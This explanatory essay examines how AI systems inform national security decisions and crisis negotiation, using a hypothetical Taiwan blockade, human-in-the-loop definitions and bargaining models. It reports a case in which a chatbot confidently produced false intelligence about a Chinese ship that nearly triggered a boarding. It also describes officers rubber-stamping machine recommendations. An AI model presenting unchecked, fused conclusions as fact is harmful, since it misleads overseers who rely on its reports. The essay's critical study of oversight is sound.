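# Human and machine roles in national security decisions and crisis negotiation

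## Who does what in a security decision, and what crisis negotiation is

National security decisions are governments' choices about threats from other states and armed groups, such as whether to use force, against what, and what to tell the other side. Militaries have long tried to give computers part of this work. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) traces the Pentagon's interest in automated data processing for commanders to the early 1960s. A ten-year programme that began in the 1980s sought to develop software to help commanders make sense of a battle. The newest software can also read intelligence, write it up and propose plans in ordinary prose. Officials usually describe the arrangement as augmentation, in which a machine supplies information, forecasts or options and a person makes the decision. "A human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions," a Pentagon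 official told Bloomberg in June 2026, in a story NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A blockade shows how much that sentence covers. Suppose a large state announces that its coast guard will inspect every ship bound for an island it claims. A rival power, which arms the island and has hinted that it would defend it, has to respond. Taiwan is the case planners worry about. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, took a group of technology and regional experts through a hypothetical Chinese blockade in which American decision-makers had an AI adviser. Cancian and Heginbotham, in *Lights Out?*, examined the military side through 26 wargames for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

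### From the first report to the message

The first sign is ships in unusual places. Satellites, radar, intercepted radio traffic and the position signals of merchant vessels each give partial information, and software is good at matching them. A Chinese firm, Jing'an, claimed that it had located more than 100 American warships over a few days in early 2026 by cross-checking ship and flight data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The claim is the company's own publicity, and the company did not answer the newspaper's questions. People still decide where to point the satellites, which intercepts to translate first and which oddities are worth an analyst's time.

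Next, someone has to work out what the ships are doing. China has rehearsed blockades of Taiwan many times since 2022, so the same formation could be a drill or a real blockade. Today an analyst weighs the evidence, writes an assessment with a stated level of confidence and defends it to colleagues. Image-recognition software can label the vessels in a photograph, and a language model can draft the whole assessment.

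A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text. It works on words or fragments of words, as Clark (2025) explains in *The Dangers of Overreliance*, and learns to estimate which fragment is likely to come next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so that by adding one fragment at a time it can answer a question, summarise a file or play a foreign minister in a simulation. Older software produces narrower outputs. An image recogniser takes a photograph and returns a label and a score, such as "frigate, 0.93", and a forecasting program takes a table of past events and returns a probability. A language model returns prose, which may contain a dozen claims of very different quality, all in the same tone. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, conclude from the way these models work that they cannot deliberate or exercise judgment, and that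 they "always make things up". The mechanism probably does not prove this much. To predict the next line of a correct calculation, a system has to get the calculation right, and only testing can show how often a given model does. Their stronger point is that fluent prose tempts users to assume that somebody careful has checked the facts.

Something similar seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. According to CNN, an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which the officers who received it treated as regular intelligence. Aircraft were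 already in the air for an operation to board the ship when officials looked more closely and called it off. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* both relay CNN's account, the latter in more detail.

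In the blockade example, the leader will want to know whether the rival would fire on a ship that ignored the inspections. Intelligence agencies answer with an estimate that their analysts have debated, and software can give a probability. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80 percent certainty four months ahead. One correct forecast is weak evidence of accuracy, because the invasion was only 1.6 times as likely under Rhombus's forecast as under a forecast of 50 percent. A proper assessment would need all of its forecasts, including those about attacks that never happened.

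Staff officers and diplomats then list the leader's options, such as escorting merchant ships through, imposing sanctions, flying in supplies or waiting. A model can add to that list in seconds and describe the likely consequences. The experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's exercise wanted to know how the system worked and why it favoured a course of action, and to weigh its advice against that of the human specialists at the table, all of which takes time. They could also imagine people deferring to the AI. One compared having it in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, whom an ordinary analyst might hesitate to contradict. Because the assistant was hypothetical, the exercise shows how experts expect to behave, which may differ from what they would do.

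Commanders also make some choices in advance. American army planners mark "decision points", moments at which they expect the commander to choose, and list the courses of action for particular events in a matrix. In the blockade, an entry might give the commander the choice of moving the carrier north or holding it back if the rival's destroyers cross a certain line. The software that reports the crossing then has considerable influence on the choice, even though the commander makes it. The essay in E-International Relations argues more generally that a decision is the output of a process, so a machine that works only on the early steps still changes the decision.

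The choice belongs to the leader. A forecast estimates what is or will be the case. Choosing also takes judgment about how much each outcome matters, in this case how to weigh the island's freedom against the risk of losing ships and sailors. A machine could recommend an answer, but Erskine and Miller see very little inclination anywhere to let one decide where nuclear weapons are concerned.

If the leader orders an escort, captains, pilots and boarding parties carry out the order, and at this step machines may act as well as advise. All the software so far has been a decision-support system, which informs or recommends but does not carry out the decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide the functions of such systems into describing,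 predicting and recommending. An automated response is an action that a machine takes by itself when conditions that people set beforehand are met. Air defences can work this way, because a missile may arrive before an officer has finished reading the warning. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* stresses how narrow the limits on such defences are. The same equipment can support a decision or respond automatically. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently.

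Finally, the leader has to tell the rival what the escort means. At present, officials draft the note, a minister or the leader approves it, and an ambassador or a hotline delivers it. A language model could translate, propose wordings and guess how the other government would read each one. The rival will also take part of the message from how close the escorts come.

### How much control an approval gives

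Writers on military AI classify these arrangements by the person's role in the "loop" of finding a target and acting on it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part while the machine operates.

Sources differ on what a person must do to be "in the loop". The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons reserves the term for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* uses a looser definition, under which the system may select the target if a person authorises the force. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes current practice as a human initiating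 the action, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates and people monitor. An officer who picks one freighter out of the traffic is in the loop by all of these standards, but one who only approves a freighter that software picked is in the loop by some of them.

Suppose intelligence suggests that a freighter heading for a blockading fleet is carrying missile parts, and the navy wants to board it. The log will show that the duty commander approved the boarding, which could have happened in several ways. The commander may have had the manifest, the photographs and an hour to review them, and sent a question back to the analyst before agreeing. Or the commander may have had a one-line summary, a confidence score and less than two minutes, because thirty other requests had to be cleared in the same hour. The commander may have approved a general rule on Monday that the software applied to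 this ship on Thursday. Or the commander may have read an ordinary-looking intelligence report without knowing that a chatbot had supplied its central fact.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as quoted in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Mysyshyn's tests were whether the person has enough information, enough time and the ability to challenge the recommendation. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, calls a person who launches an attack solely on a machine's output "a human rubber stamp" in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. Labels are little help in telling rubber-stamping from real control. Project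 Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* notes that the targeting tools Israel reportedly used in Gaza count as decision support because a human technically has to approve the selections.

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a person in the loop for every weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person can satisfy the policy by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

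*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) treats the Chinese ship case as a textbook example of automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. That description may fit the analyst, although nobody has reported what other evidence the analyst had. It fits the officers further along the chain less well, because they apparently did not know that AI had helped to produce the report and were trusting a colleague. A rule that a person must approve every boarding would not have helped them, but a note saying that AI had helped to produce the report might have. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of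 the source. People did catch the mistake, though very late.

### Deciding on a war and deciding on a target

A head of government and a few advisers decide whether to start or widen a war, often over days or weeks, and the United Nations Charter restricts when they may do so. Commanders and operators decide whether to strike a particular ship or building, sometimes within seconds. International humanitarian law, the law on how armies fight, requires them to consider whether the target is a military one and how much harm the attack would do to civilians.

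Most rules about military AI concern targeting. Erskine and Miller cite the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and the American-led political declaration of 2023, both about weapon systems. They give several reasons for this focus. Harm seems to come from the weapon, while an advisory tool looks innocuous and has civilian uses. Deliberations about war are secret, and governments do not want outsiders limiting how they deliberate. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since several governments have promised that humans will make decisions about their use.

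There is more evidence about targeting than about decisions to go to war, partly because armies strike so many targets. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that 1,000 were struck on the first day of the Iran war, and investigators can sometimes establish afterwards whether a building was correctly identified. Decisions to go to war are few, their records stay closed for decades, and nobody can rerun a crisis without the software. Machines also seem to have had less influence on these decisions. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that meaningful use of AI to set the overall aims of a military operation was probably more an aspiration than a reality. Erskine and Miller expect AI to increasingly inform decisions to go to war, but concede that this is speculative. They add that AI already contributes indirectly, through intelligence work. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use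 Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) supports this, reporting that the US command in the Middle East used the language model Claude for intelligence assessments and battle simulations as well as for identifying targets.

The two kinds of decision can overlap. Boarding one freighter is a small tactical matter, but one of CNN's sources believed that boarding a nuclear power's ship on false grounds might have started a war. Research on targeting is therefore somewhat relevant to how wars widen by accident, but much less relevant to a cabinet's deliberate choice to begin one.

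### Bargaining in a crisis

The blockading state and its rival would each prefer to get what they want without a war. Crisis bargaining is the use of threats, offers and signals by states in that position. Political scientists have a formal model of why such bargaining fails, based on what each side knows and can credibly promise. A signal is anything one side says or does to change what the other believes about its strength or intentions, such as sending escorts or keeping them ten miles back. A signal works only if the other side reads it as intended. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario in which an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot as a warning.

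Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A blockade grows more intense when the forces involved move from boarding ships to firing missiles, and its scope widens when a neighbour such as Japan joins in. Cancian and Heginbotham concluded that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain. At the higher levels of escalation in their war games, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, as Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) noted, and Chinese losses were often heavier.

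Mediation is help from a third party that has no power to impose a settlement. A neutral government might carry messages between the two governments, host the talks or suggest a form of inspection that both could accept. If either side refuses, the mediator can try again but cannot issue a ruling as a judge could.

Police forces use "crisis negotiation" to mean talks with hostage takers. In diplomacy and war, the term means bargaining between states or between armed parties, such as a government and a rebel army. Lessons from one setting may not apply to the other. Police negotiators have legal authority and usually have the building surrounded, whereas two states in a blockade can seriously harm each other, and no higher authority will enforce any agreement they reach.

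## The argument that machines should inform and people should decide

Officials who promise that a person will always decide seldom explain why a person should. Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, offer a reason. They argue that AI makes people more important in war because it makes prediction easier and so raises the value of judgment, which machines cannot supply. They made this case in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), published in the journal International Security, after explaining it more gradually in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

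### The steps of the argument

The argument begins by dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Soldiers know a similar cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Prediction is meant in the statistical sense of using available information to fill in what is missing, so it includes identifying a ship in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Judgment is the weighing of outcomes, and in a military setting it is expressed in the aims of an operation and the limits on it, such as the rules about when troops may fire.

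The second step is the empirical claim that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples, has made prediction cheaper, faster and often better, provided that there are many examples and they resemble the case at hand. Biased examples give skewed predictions, and an enemy who tampers with the examples can make the predictions worse than having none.

Goldfarb and Lindsay hold that judgment has to come from people. They think AI is of little help in deciding what an outcome is worth, because that depends on political preferences and moral values, and a machine does not understand why its predictions matter. Defenders of human control often add that voters, courts or superior officers can make a person answer for a choice.

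The conclusion draws on economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter to go with it. Similarly, when machines make predictions easier to produce, people more often have to decide what to do about them. Two earlier rounds of military automation seem to fit this pattern. Machines took over much of the moving and shooting, and later digital networks took over much of the watching and reporting. Each time, the strain moved to another part of the process, and after the second round armies had larger headquarters and better-educated staff. However, two precedents are weak support for a rule, and neither engines nor radio networks could draft an argument about what an outcome is worth, as some machines now can.

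The dividing line between people and machines does not fall in the same place for every task. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by the data available and by how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can do the work (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (mistaken targets) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

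Whether to go to war belongs in the bottom right-hand corner.

### Two leaders and one forecast

A small calculation shows what judgment contributes. A leader has a warning that a rival may attack within days, and must either act on it, say by sending the fleet to sea, or wait. Acting when no attack is coming does harm C, including the expense, the alarm among allies and the chance of provoking the rival. Waiting when the attack is real does harm L. Let p be the probability of an attack, and suppose for simplicity that the other two outcomes do no harm. The average harm is then (1 − p) × C from acting and p × L from waiting. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

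Suppose the software puts the probability of an attack, p, at 0.3. One leader thinks a missed attack would be four times as bad as a false alarm, so C = 1 and L = 4. The threshold for acting, C/(C + L), is 0.2, so this leader acts. Another thinks a false alarm is nearly as dangerous as a missed attack, because responding to it could start the war the response was meant to prevent, and sets L at 1.5. The threshold rises to 0.4, so this leader waits. Both believe the forecast and have done the arithmetic correctly. They disagree about how bad each mistake would be, and more evidence that the probability is 0.3 won't settle that.

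So far this supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, but it gives less support to their conclusion that better prediction makes judgment more valuable. Suppose better satellites raise the forecast to 0.95. Both leaders now act, as would anyone unless they thought a false alarm was more than nineteen times as bad as a missed attack. If the forecast instead falls to 0.05, both wait. Within a single decision of this kind, judgment matters less as the forecast becomes more certain.

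The argument still holds as a claim about the number of decisions, because better prediction can create more of them. A navy that becomes able to track every freighter in a strait has thousands of small choices to make instead of a handful. Even then, much depends on whether a person makes each choice. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), the economic theory behind the military argument, found that the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends a great deal on whether it makes automated decisions possible. Decisions are easy to automate when someone can write down the judgment beforehand. A leader who fixes the threshold at 0.2 exercises judgment once, and software can then apply that threshold to any number of warnings.

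Goldfarb and Lindsay expect power to gather at the top of the organisation where people can specify the judgment beforehand. Where cases are too varied for that, they expect it to spread downwards, until a corporal has to weigh the political effects of a strike and know when to distrust the software. The first pattern is in tension with the claim that AI makes people more important, because everything would depend on human judgment but hardly anyone would be exercising it. A threshold set in advance can also become outdated, for instance when an ally refuses the use of its ports and the software keeps applying a number that the leader would no longer choose.

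### Thin data and rivals who change the problem

The forecast of 0.3 depends on an estimate of how often exercises are cover for an attack. A warning system might recognise nine out of ten real preparations for an attack and wrongly flag one harmless exercise in twenty. If one exercise in a hundred is cover for an attack, a flag puts the probability of attack at about 0.15, and the leader with a threshold of 0.2 should wait. If the true rate is two in a hundred, the probability is about 0.27 and the same leader should act. Nobody can tell which rate applies to a particular pair of rivals, because there have been too few wars between them. Every Chinese formation around Taiwan so far has turned out to be a rehearsal, which is consistent with either rate.

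Rivals deliberately add to the difficulty. If AI becomes good at solving a given problem, Goldfarb and Lindsay write, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". A government that knows its fuel deliveries set off a rival's alarm can deliver fuel every month until the rival stops reacting. It can also corrupt the data, invent tactics that appear in no past example, or place its forces where any strike would cause a scandal. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to be longer and less decisive than the fast robotic wars that many writers predict.

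Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, adds legal limits on collection and secrecy between agencies to the reasons why the necessary data are often missing. Brenner still expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but doubts that it will end strategic surprise. Lindsay (2023) gives a more general cause, which is that commercial AI succeeds partly because firms work within settled institutions, and war may not provide these. Military AI will therefore probably be used mostly in the more orderly parts of an army's work.

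None of this shows that people forecast wars better than machines do. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, make this argument in *Meat Versus Machines*, the first of three essays they wrote in 2024 for the college's online journal, War Room. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of crude statistical formulas and found that the formulas did as well or better. They also cite Daniel Kahneman's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: an environment regular enough to learn from, repeated practice, and quick, clear feedback. War rarely meets any of these conditions. In early 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to fall quickly.

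This weakens the bottom right-hand corner of the table. If people have an advantage in strategy, it must come from their judgment alone, since their forecasts suffer from the same shortage of data. Meehl's result gives little support to machines either, because clinicians and formulas made predictions about many patients whose outcomes could be checked, and there are too few wars for a similar test. Hill and Gerras answer that newer systems can learn from very few examples. That is true of many tasks, but learning a new task quickly cannot show that a system is right about an event that has not happened before.

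### Who writes the question

Before anyone could do this calculation, someone had to decide that the possible events were attack or no attack and that the options were to act or wait. Suppose a staff officer adds a third option, moving the ships quietly out of port, which adds a loss of 0.1 whatever happens but would cut the loss from an attack by three quarters. With the forecast at 0.3 and L at 4, the average loss from this option is 0.4, compared with 0.7 for acting and 1.2 for waiting. With L at 1.5, it is about 0.21, compared with 0.7 and 0.45. The two leaders who disagreed would now both choose to move the ships, so the staff officer has affected the outcome more than either of them.

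Forecasts contain choices of this kind too. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines the old moral rule that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. A forecasting program cannot estimate that prospect until somebody decides what success means. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. Past wars are also a poor guide, because what counted as winning differed from one to the next.

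Whoever builds the system makes some of these choices. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded from their blockade exercise that an AI adviser would reflect the assumptions of the agency that developed it, and that the agencies with the most money would probably develop the best ones. In Washington, this could give the Defense Department more influence in a crisis and the State Department less. Erskine and Miller warn that a president might receive conflicting machine assessments from the 18 US intelligence organisations, many of which are rivals. This would be confusing but arguably safer than receiving a single assessment, because the president would at least know there was something to ask about.

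Goldfarb and Lindsay can accommodate much of this, because they count deciding which predictions to make as a human task. But then their argument rules out more than it first seems to. An AI adviser that draws up the list of options is already doing some of the work they reserve for people, even if a person makes the final choice.

### Whether a machine can judge

In their 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay described recent progress in AI as progress in prediction rather than progress towards a general artificial mind. The software they had in mind returned a label, a route or a probability. A current language model asked to compare a missed attack with a false alarm will list the considerations on each side, propose and defend values for C and L, and revise them when the user points out an omission. The claim that machines have little to offer on questions of value is no longer an accurate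 description of what they produce.

Erskine and Miller argue that language models cannot exercise judgment and that any appearance of it is an illusion. They warn that leaders may mistake this imitation for the product of ethical reflection and so hand over decisions to the models.

Their warning about leaders may well be right even if their claim about models, which is open to dispute, is wrong. Hill and Gerras point out in *Meat Versus Machines* that human thinking also has a humble physical basis, in a brain "made of meat". They follow the computer scientist John McCarthy in measuring AI by how well it serves human goals, whether or not it works as people do. By that standard, the question calls for testing whether a model weighs considerations the same way when a question is reworded, and whether it changes those weights for good reasons but not merely because the user pushes. Researchers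 have begun to run such tests with models in the role of leaders in a crisis.

The accountability argument holds whatever the outcome. A minister who sets L at 4 can lose office or stand trial for it. The company that trained the model did not win an election, and no court can punish the model. Even if a model's weights were wiser than the minister's, the public would not have authorised them. So the third premise is stronger as a claim about authority than as a claim about ability.

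It is also more demanding than it looks, because a minister who copies L = 4 from the screen is accountable for a judgment that nobody in the government has made. Erskine and Miller have a similar fear, that leaders will treat a machine as responsible and so let themselves "off the moral hook".

### Whether people go on judging

Everything above assumes that the people in charge will still exercise judgment once they are using the machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay do not list this among their steps, although they say people must put a lot of effort into guiding and checking the software.

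An exercise by Chivvis and Kavanagh imagined an AI adviser in the National Security Council, the committee of senior officials that advises the American president, and looked at its effects on speed, misperception, groupthink and the balance of power between agencies. The adviser tended to slow the experts down, partly because they stopped to question it and partly because it gave them more material to check. In one episode a fake video appeared to show Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials might well have dismissed it, but Chivvis and Kavanagh thought public anger could still have pushed Congress to demand a tougher response.

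The AI adviser could worsen groupthink or reduce it. Officials might defer to it, as the experts imagined, but it could also criticise the favoured plan or raise an option nobody had mentioned, making officials less attached to whichever proposal came first. The organisers then told the experts that China had built an AI system deep into its own decision-making and removed people from the process. The experts could no longer tell whether a Chinese move was deliberate or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that real officials would tend to read an aggressive move as deliberate, which could lead them to escalate over a software fault.

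They conclude that the policymakers' training and earlier experience with the system could be decisive. The exercise cannot show how large any of these effects would be, because it was one workshop and the published account describes no comparison group that faced the same crisis without an AI adviser.

Hill and Gerras are much less hopeful about faster kinds of war. Their second essay breaks the case for "humans with AI" into four propositions. The first is that people have valuable abilities that machines will never have, and the second is the reverse. The third is that the combined abilities exceed those of either alone, and the fourth is that people and machines together will therefore outperform either alone. Hill and Gerras doubt the first, but their main objection is that the fourth would not follow even if the other three were true, because abilities that seem complementary in theory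 may interfere with each other when time is short.

Hill and Gerras illustrate this with an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt fall behind as it speeds up, so they start eating the chocolates and stuffing them into their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates at the end of the line and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras argue that officers who must approve every step in a battle full of sensors and autonomous weapons will also fall behind and improvise. They may bundle many small recommendations into one approval, accept recommendations without reading them, or quietly change the settings so that fewer decisions reach them, while the records still show a human in the loop.

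They support this mainly by reasoning, along with published remarks from users of Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select people to bomb in Gaza. One said that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The argument is therefore strongest where people make many decisions quickly. It applies less directly to a cabinet that takes a week to decide on war, and in the Carnegie exercise the machine slowed the discussion down. But the cabinet relies on reports from lower-level staff who do work quickly, and if they have bundled or skimmed, even a careful cabinet decision will rest on information that nobody checked.

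Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect more decisions and more strain on the people who make them. They want armies to respond by educating officers better at every level, whereas Hill and Gerras want fewer human steps. That education would take sustained training, but Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring the effects on them. A former senior officer who had worked on bringing AI into combat said "maybe that hasn't been put in place" and blamed the pace of deployment.

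A run of good advice from a machine can also weaken a person's judgment. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, a system called ARGUS gives a NATO officer 60 seconds to authorise an attack. She suspects that the enemy is baiting her into firing first, but the system has been right every time that week. That record is little help to her, because an enemy exploiting the system would set the trap when she trusted it most. Psychologists' experiments measuring automation bias provide stronger evidence than this fictional scene.

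### Moral wisdom and institutional memory

Erskine and Miller's article introduces a collection of 13 others, *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, from a project that Australia's defence department helped to fund. They organise it around four complications. The first is the loss of human judgment on which rivals rely. A state trying to predict whether another will attack assumes that the people on the other side feel fear, hold back and understand signals, but these assumptions may not hold for an automated response. The second concerns individuals, who may defer to a machine or lose skills, including moral ones, that they no longer practise. The third is opacity, which makes it hard for a state to justify a war to its citizens and to other states, and hard to establish later who was responsible. The fourth is the effect on organisations such as ministries and general staffs.

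The contributors disagree most about the second. Vold, whose article Erskine and Miller describe as the more optimistic, argues that AI could strengthen the thinking of commanders who advise governments on war. Commanders rely on intuition when they are short of time. Software could narrow and rank their courses of action, help them picture how a situation might develop, and counter fatigue, for instance by prompting an exhausted general to sleep. Vold presents these as possible benefits and does not recommend that governments adopt such systems.

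Kahneman's conditions are a problem for this proposal. Few commanders have advised on the start of more than one or two wars, so there may be little reliable intuition to sharpen. Narrowing the options could also leave out the best one. The help with fatigue looks like the safest of the three, since it improves the state of the person judging without interfering in the judgment.

Renic argues that AI will damage the qualities that leaders need. He concedes that the human record is dismal. Leaders have overestimated their chances throughout history, and revenge, fear and frustration, which software does not feel, have driven states into reckless wars. But he argues that a decision about war requires what he calls a tragic sensibility, an acceptance that foresight has limits and that some wrongs have no military remedy, and that percentages encourage leaders to treat war as an engineering problem.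 His main example is Vietnam, where American officials trusted statistics and enemy body counts and dismissed the country's history and culture. He adds that in 2011 a machine would surely have predicted NATO's quick victory in Libya, but the country fell apart afterwards.

Both examples predate the systems Renic worries about and can support more than one conclusion. Vietnam shows that a focus on numbers can lead people to neglect political questions. It also shows that human decision-makers can lose their moral and political sense without AI, so keeping them in charge is not a safeguard in itself. In Libya, the key issue was which question the governments asked. A leader who asks a present-day model only whether the air campaign will succeed will get a narrow answer, but one who asks what usually happens after a government collapses will hear about militias and civil war. The danger Renic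 describes seems real to the extent that leaders ask only the first question.

Erskine and Davis shift the focus from individuals to institutions. Erskine and Miller summarise the article as arguing that the gradual spread of decision-support systems through a government will weaken its ability to learn. The state will then respond less to criticism from abroad, and so become less likely to respect the international limits on using force. Britain's inquiry into its part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is an example of this kind of learning. Investigators could read the minutes, see what ministers had believed and why, and fault the reasoning. When part of the reasoning took place inside a model, investigators may have no comparable record to read.

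This prediction is untested because no government has yet used such systems at this level for long enough. The opposite is also possible. Software can store every question officials ask it and every answer it gives, while most governments keep less complete records of informal conversations between ministers. The stored answers would not show why the model gave them, but an inquiry could ask the model the same questions again, whereas it could not recreate a retired minister's state of mind at the time.

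Two other contributors propose remedies that do not depend on better models. Heng wants governments to train decision-makers to question both the machine and their own group. Sienknecht proposes an advisory oversight body whose members would take responsibility in advance for decisions that could not otherwise be attributed to anyone. An inquiry would then have someone to question, but the decisions themselves might not improve, because the members might know as little as the leader about how the advice was produced.

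### Whether the division of roles is permanent

Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, also on the War College faculty, take nearly the opposite view from Hill and Gerras. Drawing on repeated wargames, they conclude in War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that AI is good at control, meaning processing data and running staff work, but cannot master command, which takes ethical judgment, empathy and the ability to inspire. Wargames can show how today's software performs when today's officers use it, but they are weak evidence that no future software could master command.

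Hill and Gerras want the army to treat the human advantage as a standard to surpass, and warn that rivals with other views of the world may already be trying. In the second essay they go further and suggest that a machine built to weigh risks to human beings might choose more compassionately than a person who only takes advice from a machine. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human, and less capable of complex thought and emotion, after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. If something similar happened with targets, a machine's recommendation would distort the judgment that the human was there to supply. Hiring is very different from war, though, so the finding is only a reason to run the experiment with officers.

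The argument's premises would weaken at different rates. More sensors and better models will improve some forecasts, although rivals will still deceive and wars will still be rare. The claim that machines cannot weigh values has already weakened since 2020. Accountability depends on institutions, so better software alone will not change it, but a government that keeps its leaders answerable still has to decide what to do if a rival's machines act before its own officers have read the warning. Hill and Gerras think machines will be given the choice, and that militaries may have to learn painful lessons in combat before they know whether that was right.

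## How AI could make a crisis easier or harder to settle

Each government in a crisis has its own advisers, its own software and its own view of who would win a war. Even if people make every decision on both sides, AI can affect how the crisis ends by changing what each side believes about the other and what each can credibly promise. The standard model of such bargaining comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which tries to explain why two governments sometimes fight even though both expect to be worse off for it.

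### The range of possible deals

Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a territory, and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also loses A an amount a and B an amount b, whoever wins. On average, A gets p − a from a war and B gets 1 − p − b. A prefers peace if its share, x, is more than p − a. B would keep 1 − x, so it prefers peace if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means that x must be less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer peace if x is between p − a and p + b. This is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b. If A has an even chance of winning and each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of the prize, the range is from 0.4 to 0.6.

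The costs are relative to the stakes, so a leader who cares intensely about an island has a small a even when expecting to lose thousands of sailors. The model also assumes that leaders do not seek risk for its own sake and that the states can divide what they are disputing. Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars, because governments can add money or other concessions to a deal. Princes used to buy and sell land, and Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. Nationalism has made territory harder to trade, though. In the Taiwan blockade, the two sides could compromise on the rules for inspecting ships much more easily than on sovereignty.

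Machines could affect even this simple version, because fewer people would die in a war fought with uncrewed ships and aircraft. If machines halved both costs to 0.05, the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.55. Both sides would still do better with a deal, but they would have less room for mistakes in finding one.

### When better forecasts help, and when they do not

So far both sides have known p, but in practice each has to estimate it. Suppose A estimates its chance of winning at pA, and B estimates A's chance at pB. A will accept no less than pA − a, and B will concede no more than pB + b, so they cannot agree if pA − pB is greater than a + b. If a and b are both 0.1 and the estimates are 0.7 and 0.4, no deal is possible, because A insists on at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.5. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.5, both sides would accept any share for A from 0.5 to 0.6.

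The gap between the two governments' estimates prevents a deal, and the accuracy of those estimates matters less. If both governments wrongly put A's chance of winning at 0.7 when it is really 0.5, they can still avoid war by agreeing to give A a share between 0.6 and 0.8, although B gets a worse deal than its strength justifies.

Governments sometimes disagree about how a war would go because leaders believe their own patriotic rhetoric, and sometimes because war is complicated and analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. AI could reduce both kinds of disagreement. If two governments run capable models on the same commercial satellite pictures and records of past battles, the models' forecasts should differ less than the guesses of the two general staffs. This would be especially useful to a president surrounded by optimistic generals, provided nobody had trained the model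 to please its user.

Fearon thinks that only private information can make fully rational governments disagree about who would win a war, and AI may do little about that. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about 50 percent even if it attacked immediately. Japan's estimate was better informed, because it had a much better intelligence service and knew how far its own army had improved. The Japanese repeatedly offered compromises, but the Russians refused to make real concessions because they thought that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not have convinced them by boasting about its army, and it would have spoiled its war plan by explaining it. If AI gives only one side a much better picture of the likely battle, that side will have the same difficulty convincing its opponent.

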